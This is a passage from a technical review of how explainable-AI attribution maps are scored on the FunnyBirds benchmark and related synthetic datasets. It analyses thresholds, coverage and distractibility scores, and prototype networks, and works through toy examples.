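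The benchmark penalizes omissions less. Clark and colleagues accept that a model may use only some of the shape pixels, so one of their scores measures the share of a map's importance that falls on the shapes. A map that highlights only one block of a tetromino gets full marks on this score. In the simplest task, the ground truth also includes the place where the other class's shape would have been, because an empty corner is as informative as a filled one.

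Gjølbye and colleagues developed a method that reduces the importance given to suppressors. It fits a simple linear model to the network's behavior near the image, then measures how strongly each pixel varies with that linear model's output. In the table above, the background pixel does not vary with the output, so its importance would be zero. The method consistently outperformed others on XAI-TRIS by reporting which pixels carry the signal, so it does not suit an evaluator who wants to know which pixels would change the prediction.

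Suppressors could also occur in FunnyBirds. A network could use the apparent brightness of the neutral body to correct the colors of the wings or tail for the lighting. The benchmark would not reveal this because its program never removes the body. The network could also use a background object in this way. If removing that object lowered the logit by 5 per cent or more, FunnyBirds would count it as relevant and would not penalize an explanation for including it, whereas XAI-TRIS would.

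### Finding out what the network relies on

Researchers can avoid guessing what a network has learned by setting its weights by hand. The main network in *AttributionLab* takes a picture with patches of several colors and outputs which color covers the most pixels. Its first layers detect whether each pixel has one of the listed colors, and the following layers count the matches.

The check uses only ordinary network operations. The most common is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. For whole numbers, ReLU(ReLU(*x* − *i*) − ReLU(*x* − *i* − 1)) equals 1 if *x* is greater than *i* and 0 otherwise. To recognize a red value of exactly 127, the network computes this with *i* = 126 and subtracts the result for *i* = 127, which gives 1 only when the value is 127. It does the same for green and blue, adds the three results, subtracts 2 and applies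 another ReLU, so the output is 1 only when all three values match.

The logit for each color is the number of matching pixels. Every pixel in a patch therefore matters equally, so the correct explanation is known. If a method fails to find these pixels, its explanation is wrong because of the method or its settings. For example, Integrated Gradients compares the image with a blank reference image. It failed the test with a black reference and passed when the reference had the true background color, a very dark gray.

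The color counter has 17 layers and about 675,000 parameters, but its calculation is far more orderly than training is likely to produce, so a method that passes the test may still fail on trained networks. It is also unclear how to set the weights by hand for a network that recognizes birds from different viewpoints. *XAI-Units* provides handcrafted models for its seven types of tabular data, but for its image datasets, which place shapes or dinosaurs on textured backgrounds, it has to assume a well-trained model that relies on the foreground.

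Interventions work on any trained network. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues argue that importance scores produced by interventions remain valid even when the model is often wrong, and they apply interventions to models whose F1 scores (a common measure of classification performance) range from 0.63 to 0.98. *DECAF* (You, 2026) also measures behavior from predictions, having found that some models did not learn what their training data were designed to teach.

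Removing one part at a time can miss parts that matter, because other parts may compensate, as the tail and wings do when the toy bird of class 1 loses its beak. If a network met its training target perfectly, removing any one of the three parts would leave the probability of class 1 unchanged, so none of them would seem to matter, yet removing any two would cut that probability to 50 per cent.

This also applies to most of FunnyBirds. The 50 species have five parts each, which makes 250 possible single removals. About ten pairs of species differ in only one part, so only about 20 of these removals leave more than one compatible species. In the other 92 per cent, the training target is still complete certainty about the original species. The logit may fall even when the probability does not, but the training penalty depends only on differences between logits, so it does not determine how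 far any one logit should fall. Removing parts in pairs or larger groups would reveal more of this shared reliance. Five parts give only 31 groups to test per image, though the number roughly doubles with each additional part.

In the controlled synthetic data check, Hesse and colleagues instead handle the uncertainty by comparing each explanation with the sufficient set it matches best. This avoids penalizing a method because the network used one valid set rather than another. It would solve the problem in the two-image experiment by giving full credit to an explanation that marked only the edge object.

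But the sufficient set that best matches the explanation may not be the one the network uses. If a network recognizes class 1 of the toy dataset from its tail and wings, an explanation that names the beak and tail still gets a perfect score. An evaluator could narrow down which sets earn full credit by showing the network birds with only one sufficient set left. If the network recognizes class 1 from the tail and wings but not from the beak and tail, the second set should not earn full credit for that network. The test would be fair because training has already made such images familiar to the network. However, it would show only which sets the network can use, and the network may still rely on just one of them when the whole bird is visible.

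## Turning an explanation into a list of important parts

The answer key for a FunnyBirds image is a list of parts, such as {beak, tail}. An explanation of the same image may be a heatmap with 65,536 values, a mask that marks some pixels, or a few boxes. Before scoring the explanation, the evaluator has to decide which parts it marks as important. This decision can affect the result as much as the explanation method does.

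Hesse and colleagues use two "interface functions", which an evaluator writes once for each type of explanation. The first, PI, gives each part an importance score. The second, P, returns the set of parts that count as important at a threshold *t*. The controlled synthetic data check, distractibility and two related checks need only P. Two other FunnyBirds scores, single deletion and target sensitivity, need PI. Single deletion tests whether the explanation ranks the parts correctly, and target sensitivity tests whether it changes appropriately when the evaluator asks about a different class.

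### A rule for each type of explanation

For an attribution map, PI is the sum of the map's values inside the part. The renderer's pixel labels show where the part is, and the evaluator uses a 5-by-5 kernel to widen that region by two pixels on every side so that the sum includes the part's edges. Small parts grow proportionally more. The area of a 10-by-10-pixel square increases by 96 per cent, while that of a 60-by-60-pixel square increases by 14 per cent.

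A part belongs to P if its PI exceeds a fraction *t* of the sum *S* of all the values in the map:

P = {parts *p* for which PI(*p*) > *t* × *S*}

Hesse and colleagues apply the same two rules to attention rollout, an explanation method for vision transformers. These networks process an image as a sequence of patches, and rollout estimates how much each patch contributes to the output. Rollout produces the same map for every class, so they cannot compute target sensitivity for it.

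LIME divides the image into segments and, in the form that FunnyBirds uses, marks each pixel as important or unimportant. A part belongs to P if LIME marks at least *t* per cent of its pixels as important. Hesse and colleagues leave PI undefined because a mask has no degrees of importance, but they enter zero for the two scores that need PI and include both in the overall average. LIME therefore averages only about 0.3, despite completeness scores of 0.86 to 0.91. The zeros do not show that LIME ranks parts badly. An evaluator could have based PI on the weights that LIME fits to the segments before the result is reduced to a mask.

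ProtoPNet's explanation is a set of stored examples, or prototypes, each with a bounding box around the matching region of the image. To calculate PI, the evaluator fills each box with the prototype's similarity score multiplied by the weight that connects the prototype to the class. The evaluator then adds the boxes for all the class's prototypes into one map, and a part's PI is the sum of the map's values inside that part. A part belongs to P if at least *t* per cent of its pixels lie inside the boxes, regardless of the values in them.

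The threshold is a share of the whole map's total for attribution maps and attention, and a share of the part's own area for masks and boxes. With a threshold of 2 per cent, a mask that covers 80 pixels of a 4,000-pixel wing puts the wings in P.

### A worked example

Suppose an attribution map for a class 1 bird from the toy dataset has a total of 200, divided as follows.

| Region | Sum of values | Share of total | *t* = 2% | *t* = 10% | *t* = 30% |
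|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beak | 68 | 34% | in P | in P | in P |
| Tail | 50 | 25% | in P | in P | – |
| Wings | 24 | 12% | in P | in P | – |
| Eyes | 8 | 4% | in P | – | – |
| Feet | 2 | 1% | – | – | – |
| One background object | 12 | 6% | in P | – | – |
| Body and rest of scene | 36 | 18% | not eligible | not eligible | not eligible |

At 2 per cent, the cutoff is 4 and P contains the beak, tail, wings, eyes and background object. At 10 per cent, the cutoff is 20 and P contains the beak, tail and wings. At 30 per cent, the cutoff is 60 and P contains only the beak. The body can never belong to P because the program never removes it, but its values still count towards the total.

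The list changes only when *t* passes one of the shares in the table. Any threshold from 6 per cent to just under 12 per cent gives {beak, tail, wings}.

### Choosing the threshold

A low threshold makes P longer, so P is more likely to cover a sufficient set but also to include irrelevant parts. In the example, a threshold of 2 per cent includes the eyes, which are the same in every class, and a background object. A threshold of 30 per cent leaves only half of the sufficient set {beak, tail}. Hesse and colleagues automatically choose the *t* that best balances the coverage scores and distractibility.

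Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) specify 80 candidate thresholds in *FunnyBirds Framework*, the documentation for their evaluation code. Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), who used the benchmark to test a less noisy variant of Integrated Gradients, give the range as 0.01 to 0.50 in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*. In the documentation's sample run, which explains a ResNet-50 with Input×Gradient, the best threshold is 0.0162, so a part counts as important even if it receives only 1.6 per cent of the map's total. This threshold is consistent with both descriptions, because it is the second value on a grid of 80 evenly spaced thresholds from 0.01 to 0.50.

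The code appears to tune *t* on the test images. One command prints both the scores and the best threshold, the documentation mentions no separate images for tuning, and the dataset has only a training set and a test set. This probably inflates the scores only slightly, because *t* is a single number chosen from 80 options using 500 images. An evaluator could avoid the problem by choosing *t* on some of the training images.

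The computer chooses the threshold using the correct answers, which a person looking at a heatmap does not have. This second advantage would remain even if the threshold were tuned on other images. The scores therefore measure how well an explanation does with a well-chosen threshold, and users may choose a worse one.

Each combination of model and explanation method also gets its own threshold. This is reasonable because methods differ in how widely they spread their values, and a single threshold could favor some of them arbitrarily. But separate thresholds can hide a fault. Suppose the map in the example had another 1,800 units spread over empty parts of the scene, for a total of 2,000. The shares of the beak, tail and wings would fall to 3.4, 2.5 and 1.2 per cent, and those of the background object and the eyes to 0.6 and 0.4 per cent. At a threshold of 1 per cent, P would again be {beak,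 tail, wings}, so this map would get the same scores as the original, even though the added values make up 90 per cent of its total.

Distractibility penalizes values on the background only if they put a separate object into P. The interface functions have a switch that adds background objects to the candidates, which is necessary because these objects are among the irrelevant parts in Distractibility. The switch does not affect the controlled synthetic data check, because the sufficient sets contain only bird parts.

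### Negative values

Some attribution maps contain negative values, which mark pixels that lower the class score. These values can reduce the total and therefore the cutoff for P. If the body and the rest of the scene in the example summed to −144 instead of 36, the total would fall from 200 to 20, and the 30 per cent cutoff would fall from 60 to 6. P would then grow from the beak alone to the beak, tail, wings, eyes and background object, even though the values on those parts would be unchanged.

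If the total is negative, raising the threshold lowers the cutoff and can make the list of important parts longer. The documentation's sample output for PI gives −1.25 for the beak, −0.504 for the feet, −0.501 for the wings, −0.040 for the eyes and 0.3185 for the tail. If the rest of that map summed to zero, the total would be about −1.98. Under the rule as written, a 10 per cent threshold would put the cutoff at −0.198, which the tail and eyes exceed. A 30 per cent threshold would put it at −0.593, which the feet and wings exceed as well.

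Positive and negative values can also cancel within a part. If half of a wing sums to 30 and the other half to −28, PI is only 2, although the map shows the wing affecting the score strongly in both directions.

Taking absolute values before summing prevents all three problems, but it discards the difference between evidence for a class and evidence against it. Hesse and colleagues tested Integrated Gradients both ways on three networks. With absolute values, the controlled synthetic data check rose by 0.03 to 0.07 and distractibility fell by at most 0.02, while target sensitivity fell by 0.08 to 0.17. They suspect negative values help identify regions that do not belong to the class. Some of the gain in coverage may come from better translation of the map into a list of parts, without the map itself being more informative.

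### Coarse maps and large parts

Grad-CAM builds its heatmap from a network's late layers, whose grid is much coarser than the image. For ResNet-50 and a 256-by-256-pixel image, this grid is typically 8 by 8, so each cell covers a block 32 pixels wide. When the network responds to an eye smaller than a cell, most of the resulting value falls on the head, the beak or the scenery. The eye may then fall below the cutoff, and a neighboring part that didn't matter may exceed it.

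Hesse and colleagues suggest that poor localization and small parts may explain why Grad-CAM and RISE tend to omit parts they should include. In one of their illustrations, with a threshold of 2 per cent, Grad-CAM's list is shorter than the minimal sufficient set. This does not show whether the method missed the omitted parts or found them but blurred them. The difference may not matter to someone reading the heatmap, but it does to a researcher trying to improve the method.

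Adding up values also favors large parts. A map that gives every pixel the same value contains no information, but at a threshold of 2 per cent, P still contains every part that, after widening, covers more than 1,311 of the 65,536 pixels. The wings and tail could easily be that large, and in the toy dataset they form a sufficient set.

Averaging the values within each part would remove this advantage, but a few high values on an eye could then rank it above a whole wing. Summing makes sense for Integrated Gradients because its values add up to the difference between the logits for the image and a reference image, so the sum within a part is that part's share of the difference. Grad-CAM's values have no such meaning, so there is less reason to sum them.

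### Comparing different types of explanation

ProtoPNet shows how much can depend on the way an explanation is translated into a list of parts. Opłatek, Rymarczyk and Zieliński (2024), in *Revisiting FunnyBirds evaluation framework for prototypical parts networks*, object to using bounding boxes because ProtoPNet computes a more precise similarity map for each prototype, which shows how closely every region of the image matches it. They multiply each map by the prototype's weight for the class, add the maps together and treat the result as an ordinary attribution map.

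In one example, the boxes give the eyes an importance of 333 and the similarity maps give them zero. In another, the only minimal sufficient set is {tail, wings}, but the boxes put all five parts in P at thresholds of 1, 10, 25 and 50 per cent. The threshold has no effect because the boxes cover so much of the bird. The similarity maps select the feet and wings at 1 and 10 per cent, only the wings at 25 per cent and nothing at 50 per cent. These lists are shorter, but all omit the tail.

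Opłatek and colleagues first reported that similarity maps reduced ProtoPNet's score on the controlled synthetic data check from 0.93 to 0.58 and raised its distractibility from 0.58 to 0.83. They had compared the published FunnyBirds scores with results from their own models and their own version of the code. When they later used the official code, the score on the controlled synthetic data check fell only from 0.93 to 0.89, and distractibility rose only from 0.58 to 0.61.

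They also found an error in the official code for ProtoPNet. Correcting it raised the two scores that use PI, single deletion from 0.24 to 0.75 and target sensitivity from 0.46 to 0.56, and left the other scores almost unchanged. Single deletion is a rank correlation rescaled to run from 0 to 1, so the original score corresponds to a correlation of −0.52, worse than ranking the parts at random, and the corrected score to a correlation of 0.50. Hesse and colleagues had attributed the low scores to ProtoPNet's poor localization and to similarities that made little sense to people, but the code error caused most of the problem for single deletion.

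The case for similarity maps is not conclusive, because ProtoPNet normally shows its users boxes. A user learns very little from a box around the whole bird, so an evaluator interested in what users learn should penalize it. Similarity maps are better for testing how accurately the network's own calculation locates the evidence.

Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no single correct way to write the interface functions, since people also interpret explanations differently. They call comparisons between types of explanation "not absolutely fair," advise caution, and color their charts by type as a reminder. They defend the common framework by arguing that finding the important regions and their relative importance is a basic task for any explanation of an image classifier.

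Some later papers have changed the original translation. Turbé, Bjelogrlic and colleagues (2025), in *Tell me why*, introduce a new prototype network and adapt PI in a similar way to Opłatek and colleagues. Comparing prototype networks across papers therefore requires checking which translation each paper used and, for ProtoPNet, whether the scores predate the correction to the code.

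## Scoring whether an explanation covers a sufficient set of parts

After an evaluator turns an explanation into a list of important parts, P, FunnyBirds uses three scores to check whether the list is complete. The controlled synthetic data check (CSDC) compares the list with the rules of the dataset. The preservation check (PC) and the deletion check (DC) remove parts of the bird, based on the list, and test whether the model's prediction changes.

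### Comparing the list with the sufficient sets

The table of classes gives every class one or more sufficient part sets, *S*₁, *S*₂ and so on. For each image, the CSDC finds the set that the explanation covers best and records the share of its parts that the explanation names. The final score is the average over *N* images:

CSDC = (1/*N*) × Σ maxᵢ ( |P ∩ *S*ᵢ| / |*S*ᵢ| )

Here |P ∩ *S*ᵢ| is the number of parts in both the list and the set, |*S*ᵢ| is the number of parts in the set, and Σ adds up the results for all the images. *N* is the number of images the model classifies correctly.

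A class 1 bird from the toy dataset has three minimal sufficient sets: {beak, tail}, {beak, wings} and {tail, wings}. The list {beak} covers half of each of the first two sets and none of the third, so it scores 0.5. The list {beak, wings} scores 1, and {eyes, feet} scores 0.

The formula takes the best match because an accurate model needs only one sufficient set, and the evaluator doesn't know which one the model uses. If the formula averaged over the three sets instead, {beak, wings} would score only 0.67. An explanation would then need to include all three informative parts to get full marks, even if the model used only two.

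Because the formula divides by the size of the set, a score of 1 always means complete coverage, whether the set has two parts or four. Dividing by the length of the explanation's list would instead measure precision, and a method would lose points for naming extra parts.

Hesse and colleagues describe comparing an explanation with the minimal sufficient set that shares the most parts with it, but their formula uses the set with the largest fraction of its parts covered. Suppose the minimal sets are {tail, wings} and {beak, tail, eyes, feet}, and an explanation names the beak, tail, wings and eyes. Under the description, it scores 0.75 because it covers three of the four parts in the larger set. Under the formula, it scores 1 because it covers all of {tail, wings}. The formula is the better rule, since this explanation contains a sufficient set.

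### Partial credit

Half a set earns half a point, although it isn't enough to identify the bird. This is reasonable in the toy dataset, where the beak narrows four classes down to two. The parts are less equal in FunnyBirds, where knowing the tail narrows 50 species down to about six on average and knowing the eyes narrows them to about 17, but each counts as one part. Partial credit is hardest to defend when two features are informative only in combination, like the brightness of the two shapes in one of the XAI-TRIS tasks, because either one alone would still earn half a point.

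An all-or-nothing score would avoid this problem, but an explanation that missed one part of a set would score the same as one that missed every part.

Counting only minimal sets keeps partial credit from rewarding useless parts. Otherwise, {beak, wings, eyes, feet} would count as a sufficient set for class 1, and the list {eyes, feet} would score 0.5. The same explanations get full marks either way, because any list that covers a larger sufficient set also covers the minimal set inside it.

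### Testing the list on the model

For the preservation check, the program removes every bird part not in P and runs the model again. For the deletion check, it removes the parts in P.

PC = (number of images for which the prediction stays the same with only the parts in P) / *N*

DC = (number of images for which the prediction changes without the parts in P) / *N*

Nauta and colleagues classify both as tests of output-completeness, meaning whether the explanation contains enough information to account for the model's output. Neither score uses the sufficient sets. Both compare the new prediction with the model's original one, so they can include misclassified images. Those images introduce a small mismatch, because the explanation concerns the bird's true class while the original prediction is some other class.

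Both checks record only whether the predicted class changes, so they can register a fall in its probability from 51 to 49 per cent but not one from 99 to 55 per cent. Nauta and colleagues also allow versions that measure the change in confidence, which would distinguish these cases better.

### Three explanations of a toy model

Suppose a model predicts class 1 only when the beak and wings of class 1 are both visible, and ignores the tail. It could learn this rule from complete birds, because the beak and wings together distinguish all four classes. Three explanations of its prediction for a class 1 bird would score as follows.

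| Parts named | CSDC | PC | DC | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {beak, wings} | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| {beak, wings, eyes} | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| {tail, wings} | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.67 |

The list {beak, wings} describes the model exactly. It is a sufficient set, the model still predicts class 1 when only these parts remain, and the prediction changes when they are removed. Adding the eyes, which the model ignores, makes the explanation worse but lowers none of the three scores.

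The list {tail, wings} is wrong about the model, but it gets a full score on the CSDC because the tail and wings are sufficient under the rules of the dataset. The preservation check exposes the error because the model no longer predicts class 1 when only the tail and wings are left, without the beak. The deletion check misses the error because removing the wings is enough to change the prediction, whatever else the list contains.

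FunnyBirds averages the three scores before combining them with distractibility, so this explanation would still get 0.67 for coverage. An evaluator who suspects a model uses only some of the sufficient sets should therefore look at the PC separately. Training on incomplete birds makes the problem less likely.

The CSDC is useful when a model gives the right answer by luck. A classifier has to choose a class even for a bare bird. If it always chooses class 1 for bare birds, an explanation that includes no parts passes the preservation check for every class 1 bird, but its CSDC is 0.

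The preservation check can also be fairer than the CSDC when a part is hidden. The CSDC may deduct points for leaving out a hidden tail, but removing that tail barely changes the image, so the prediction should stay the same.

In the results of Hesse and colleagues, the PC is lower than the CSDC in all 11 combinations of model and explanation method with a CSDC below 0.9, and at least as high in all seven with a CSDC of 0.94 or more. The PC may be lower in the first group because incomplete lists earn partial credit on the CSDC but often fail the preservation check outright. In the second group, some of the remaining CSDC errors may involve parts that were hidden or that the model didn't need.

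### Long lists

An explanation that names all five parts does well on every check. It covers every sufficient set, so its CSDC is 1. The preservation check removes nothing, so the prediction cannot change. The deletion check leaves a bird with none of the five parts, and a model choosing among 50 species would repeat its original answer only about 2 per cent of the time. Distractibility is meant to penalize such explanations.

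Even random lists score well if they are long enough. The next table shows the toy model's average scores over all possible lists of each length.

| Number of parts named | CSDC | PC | DC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.60 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

An evaluator would get a CSDC of 0.85 here by picking three parts at random, so that score is weak evidence of a good explanation. The preservation check is much harder to pass by chance, because the list must include both parts that this model uses.

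Nauta and colleagues recommend comparing the preservation and deletion checks with random choices, mainly because distorting an image can in itself change a model's output. Rendering the bird again largely avoids that distortion, but list length is another good reason to compare with random choices. The 24 combinations that Hesse and colleagues report do not include a random baseline. A useful baseline would replace each explanation with a random list of the same number of parts.

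### When either of two parts is enough

The deletion check works differently when parts are redundant. Suppose that in another dataset, class 1 has a unique beak and unique wings. Then {beak} and {wings} are each a minimal sufficient set. A second toy model predicts class 1 if it detects either part.

| Model | Parts named | CSDC | PC | DC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needs both beak and wings | {beak} | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
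| Needs either beak or wings | {beak} | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Needs either beak or wings | {beak, wings} | 1 | 1 | 1 |

For the model that needs only one of the parts, an explanation that names just the beak is enough for the CSDC and the preservation check. That explanation fails the deletion check because the model can still make its prediction from the wings. To pass the deletion check, an explanation has to name every part that could support the prediction by itself.

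Whether the explanation should fail depends on its purpose. It is true of this model that the beak was enough, but a user who wants to know what would overturn the prediction also needs to know about the wings.

Explanation methods differ in which of these questions they try to answer. *The Struggles of Feature-Based Explanations* (2020) compares minimal sufficient subsets with Shapley values, which average a feature's contribution over every order of adding the features. The part added last changes the output in the model that needs both parts, while the part added first changes it in the model where either part is enough. Each part comes first in half the orders and last in the other half, so the beak and wings each get a Shapley value of 0.5 in both models, and you can't tell from these values whether the model needs both parts or only one.

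A minimal sufficient subset would reveal this, since it is {beak, wings} for one model and either {beak} or {wings} for the other. But the same paper points out that many methods return only one subset even when there are several. Such a method could describe the second toy model correctly and still get a DC of 0.

Sometimes an explanation omits a redundant part by accident. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) warns that SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values, and related methods may give unequal scores to two features that carry exactly the same information. If only one score exceeds the threshold, P will contain only one of the parts. The deletion check can detect this omission, but the CSDC will not.

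An evaluator can test for redundancy by rendering the bird with both parts, with each part alone and with neither. If the output is 1 for class 1 and 0 otherwise, the interaction between the parts is:

output with both − output with beak only − output with wings only + output with neither

This equals 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1 for the model that needs both parts, and 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 for the model that needs either.

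*Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) describes a related experiment on text classifiers. The experimenters planted invented words in the training data. One word determined a label by itself, two others were interchangeable, and another two determined a label only when they appeared together. The model learned all three rules with at least about 97 per cent accuracy, but the pattern of interactions expected from each rule did not always appear. It appeared in every test item with interchangeable words, in 35 to 38 per cent of items with a single decisive word, and in 3 to 6 per cent of items that needed two words together.

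Redundancy is common in FunnyBirds. About 35 per cent of the species that can be identified from the tail and wings alone can also be identified from the beak, eyes and feet. If an explanation named only the tail and wings, and those parts were deleted, a network that met its training target perfectly would still classify these birds correctly. For the other species, if it guessed at random among those matching the remaining parts, its prediction would stay the same about 62 per cent of the time overall. The explanation would get a DC of only about 0.38, despite naming a sufficient set.

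Longer lists would score much higher. If the explanation named everything except the tail, the network could be right for at most 9 of the 50 species after the deletion, one for each tail variant, so the DC would be at least 0.82. Hesse and colleagues report a DC between 0.85 and 0.92 for Integrated Gradients, depending on the network. Either it usually names four or five parts, or it names fewer and the networks use the remaining parts less than their training encourages. The average scores aren't enough to tell which is true.

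### Models that explain themselves with prototypes

Prototype networks such as ProtoPNet classify an image by comparing its patches with prototypes, and this comparison is also the explanation. Nauta and Seifert (2023), in *The Co-12 Recipe for Evaluating Interpretable Part-Prototype Image Classifiers*, therefore hold that, by design, the reasoning of these models is correct and their explanations are output-complete. They see one remaining source of error in how the model turns a prototype in its internal representation into a visible region of an image.

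They recommend testing this step with the controlled synthetic data check. Researchers had already used simple versions of this check. Yeh and co-authors generated images of colored shapes, where only a few shapes determined the class, and checked whether the explanations included those few. Gautam and co-authors added a yellow square to images and checked whether the prototypes revealed it.

Nauta and Seifert also point out that if a prototype represents a car tire, masking one tire will have little effect because the model can match the prototype to another. An evaluator should therefore remove every patch that closely resembles the prototype. FunnyBirds partly addresses this by treating each pair of wings, eyes or feet as a single part.

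Later results suggest that completeness by design does not extend to the regions the models highlight. Turbé and colleagues tested four prototype networks on FunnyBirds, including their own ProtoFM.

| Network | Accuracy | Prototypes per prediction | CSDC | PC | DC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIP-Net | 0.99 | 2 | 0.45 | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| ST-ProtoPNet | 1.00 | 20 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| ProtoViT | 0.94 | 504 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
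| ProtoFM | 0.96 | 6 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.94 |

PIP-Net classifies 99 per cent of the birds correctly, but its prediction stays the same only 22 per cent of the time when all parts except those in its explanation are removed. The network must be using information from elsewhere in the image. It can do so because its internal features at one location can depend on a much larger area than the patch the model displays. The prototype scores may therefore fully determine the output even though the highlighted regions leave out much of the evidence.

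ProtoViT has the opposite problem. It scores at least 0.93 on all three checks but uses an average of 504 prototypes per prediction and scores only 0.40 for distractibility. ProtoFM does about as well on coverage with six prototypes and scores 0.92 for distractibility, so high coverage doesn't require marking everything.

Scores on these checks also depend on whether the explanation uses bounding boxes or similarity maps. With the corrected FunnyBirds code, Opłatek and colleagues found that switching from boxes to similarity maps lowered ProtoPNet's PC from 0.91 to 0.84 and its DC from 0.93 to 0.89. The likely reason is that the boxes are large. Hesse and colleagues found that 18.5 per cent of the image patches ProtoPNet highlighted contained four or five bird parts, and 26.3 per cent contained none.

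Overall scores can hide such differences. *ProtoQuant* (Janusz, Wróbel and colleagues, 2026) reports an overall FunnyBirds score of 0.73 for its new prototype network, compared with 0.48 for ProtoPNet. The 0.48 matches the result published before the code correction. Recalculating ProtoPNet's overall score from the corrected results gives about 0.69 with boxes and 0.74 with similarity maps, so most or all of ProtoQuant's apparent advantage disappears. The overall score also combines coverage with distractibility, single deletion and target sensitivity, so it does not show which network's explanations cover more of a sufficient set.

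## Scoring whether an explanation avoids irrelevant parts

An explanation that names every part passes all three coverage checks. Distractibility is the score that counts against it. For each test image, the program renders the scene again without one item, which can be a bird part or a background object, and records the logit for the class. It then restores that item and removes the next one. Hesse and colleagues call an item irrelevant if removing it lowers the logit by less than 5 per cent. The evaluator counts how many of these items the explanation names:

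D = 1 − (1/*N*) × Σ ( |P ∩ U| / |U| )

Here U is the set of irrelevant items in an image, |P ∩ U| is the number of them on the explanation's list, and Σ sums the results over all *N* images. Because of the subtraction, a high score means the explanation lists few irrelevant items.

The toy model in the previous section needed the beak and wings of class 1 to predict that class. Suppose its logit for a complete bird is 10 and the scene contains two background objects.

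| Item removed | Logit without it | Drop | Irrelevant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beak | 6 | 40% | no |
| Wings | 7 | 30% | no |
| Tail | 9.8 | 2% | yes |
| Eyes | 9.9 | 1% | yes |
| Feet | 10 | 0% | yes |
| First background object | 9.9 | 1% | yes |
| Second background object | 9.9 | 1% | yes |

Five items are irrelevant. The list {beak, wings} includes none of them and scores 1. The list {beak, wings, eyes} includes one of the five and scores 0.8. The list {tail, wings} also includes one and scores 0.8, even though it leaves out the beak, because distractibility doesn't measure omissions.

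These figures assume that an explanation's list of important parts can include background objects. The FunnyBirds code has an option for this, but Myana and colleagues define the list over bird parts only. Taken literally, their definition would exclude background objects from the list but still count them in the denominator. An explanation that highlighted the whole image would then score 0.4 here instead of 0. Papers that report distractibility should state which version they used.

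### The completeness score

Hesse and colleagues combine distractibility with the three coverage scores:

Completeness = ½ × ( (CSDC + PC + DC) / 3 + D )

Distractibility makes up half of the total and each coverage score a sixth. The toy model gives these results:

| Items named | Average of CSDC, PC and DC | D | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| {beak, wings} | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| {beak, wings, eyes} | 1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
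| {tail, wings} | 0.67 | 0.8 | 0.73 |
| Every part and object | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Nothing | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Each item with a probability of one half | 0.56 | 0.5 | 0.53 |

An explanation that includes no parts fails all the coverage checks. It contains none of the parts in a sufficient set, the model doesn't predict class 1 for a bare bird, and deleting nothing doesn't change the prediction.

Useless explanations therefore score about 0.5, and the informative part of the scale runs from there to 1. The lowest completeness score that Hesse and colleagues report is 0.54, for Input×Gradient on a vision transformer. This is hardly better than the score of an empty list.

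An evaluator could give both extremes a score of 0 by replacing the ordinary mean with the harmonic mean, 2*ab*/(*a* + *b*), which is zero when either number is zero. The list {beak, wings, eyes} would then score 0.89, and {tail, wings} would stay at 0.73. The random list would also stay at 0.53, so the evaluator would still need a random baseline.

Distractibility can distinguish methods that score almost the same on the coverage checks. On a ResNet-50, Myana and colleagues compare their own method with IDGI, an earlier variant of Integrated Gradients. Their method averages 0.94 on coverage and IDGI averages 0.93, but their distractibility scores are 0.87 and 0.79, respectively.

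The completeness score also shows how the choice of threshold works. If the attribution map from the earlier worked example gives nothing to the second background object, the toy model produces these scores:

| Threshold | Items named | Coverage | D | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | beak, tail, wings, eyes, one object | 1 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| 5% | beak, tail, wings, one object | 1 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
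| 10% | beak, tail, wings | 1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 20% | beak, tail | 0.67 | 0.8 | 0.73 |
| 30% | beak | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 |

The best threshold is 10 per cent, with a score of 0.9. The map can't score higher because it ranks the useless tail above the wings, so any threshold low enough to include the wings also includes the tail.

### Crowded scenes

Imprecise explanations score better on distractibility in crowded scenes. For example, an explanation can outline the bird without any information about the model, marking all five parts as important but no objects. In the toy scene, it marks three of the five irrelevant items, so it scores 0.4 on distractibility and 0.7 on completeness. With 20 background objects instead of two, it marks three of 23, and the scores rise to 0.87 and 0.93.

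The outline is a more worrying trivial explanation than the empty list, because some real heatmaps look much like it. An evaluator can detect it by calculating distractibility separately for bird parts and background objects. The outline would score 0 on the parts and 1 on the objects, no matter how many objects are in the scene.

Hidden items raise the score in a similar way. A tail hidden behind the body counts as irrelevant, but an attribution map cannot highlight it because none of its pixels are visible. Leaving out items with no visible pixels would solve this. The evaluator also needs a rule for images in which no item is irrelevant, since the formula would divide by zero. Such images should be rare when the scene includes background objects.

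### Weaknesses of the 5 per cent rule

The list of irrelevant items comes from tests on the model itself, but removing one item at a time and checking a single logit can produce the wrong list.

The most serious problem occurs when either of two parts is enough for the prediction. Suppose a model recognizes class 1 from either the beak or the wings, with a logit of 10 for the complete bird, 9.8 without one of the two parts and 2 without both. Removing either part alone lowers the logit by only 2 per cent, so the rule classifies both as irrelevant, although the prediction depends entirely on them. If the other three parts and the two objects are also irrelevant, the correct explanation {beak, wings} includes two of the seven items classified as irrelevant and scores 0.71. Its completeness score is 0.86, and no other list does better. Naming both parts raises an explanation's score on the deletion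 check but lowers its distractibility score.

This kind of redundancy is probably common in FunnyBirds, where removing one part usually leaves enough others to identify the species. In *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, Yang and Kim (2019) raised the related objection that deletion tests in general assume a single set of important features when there may be several.

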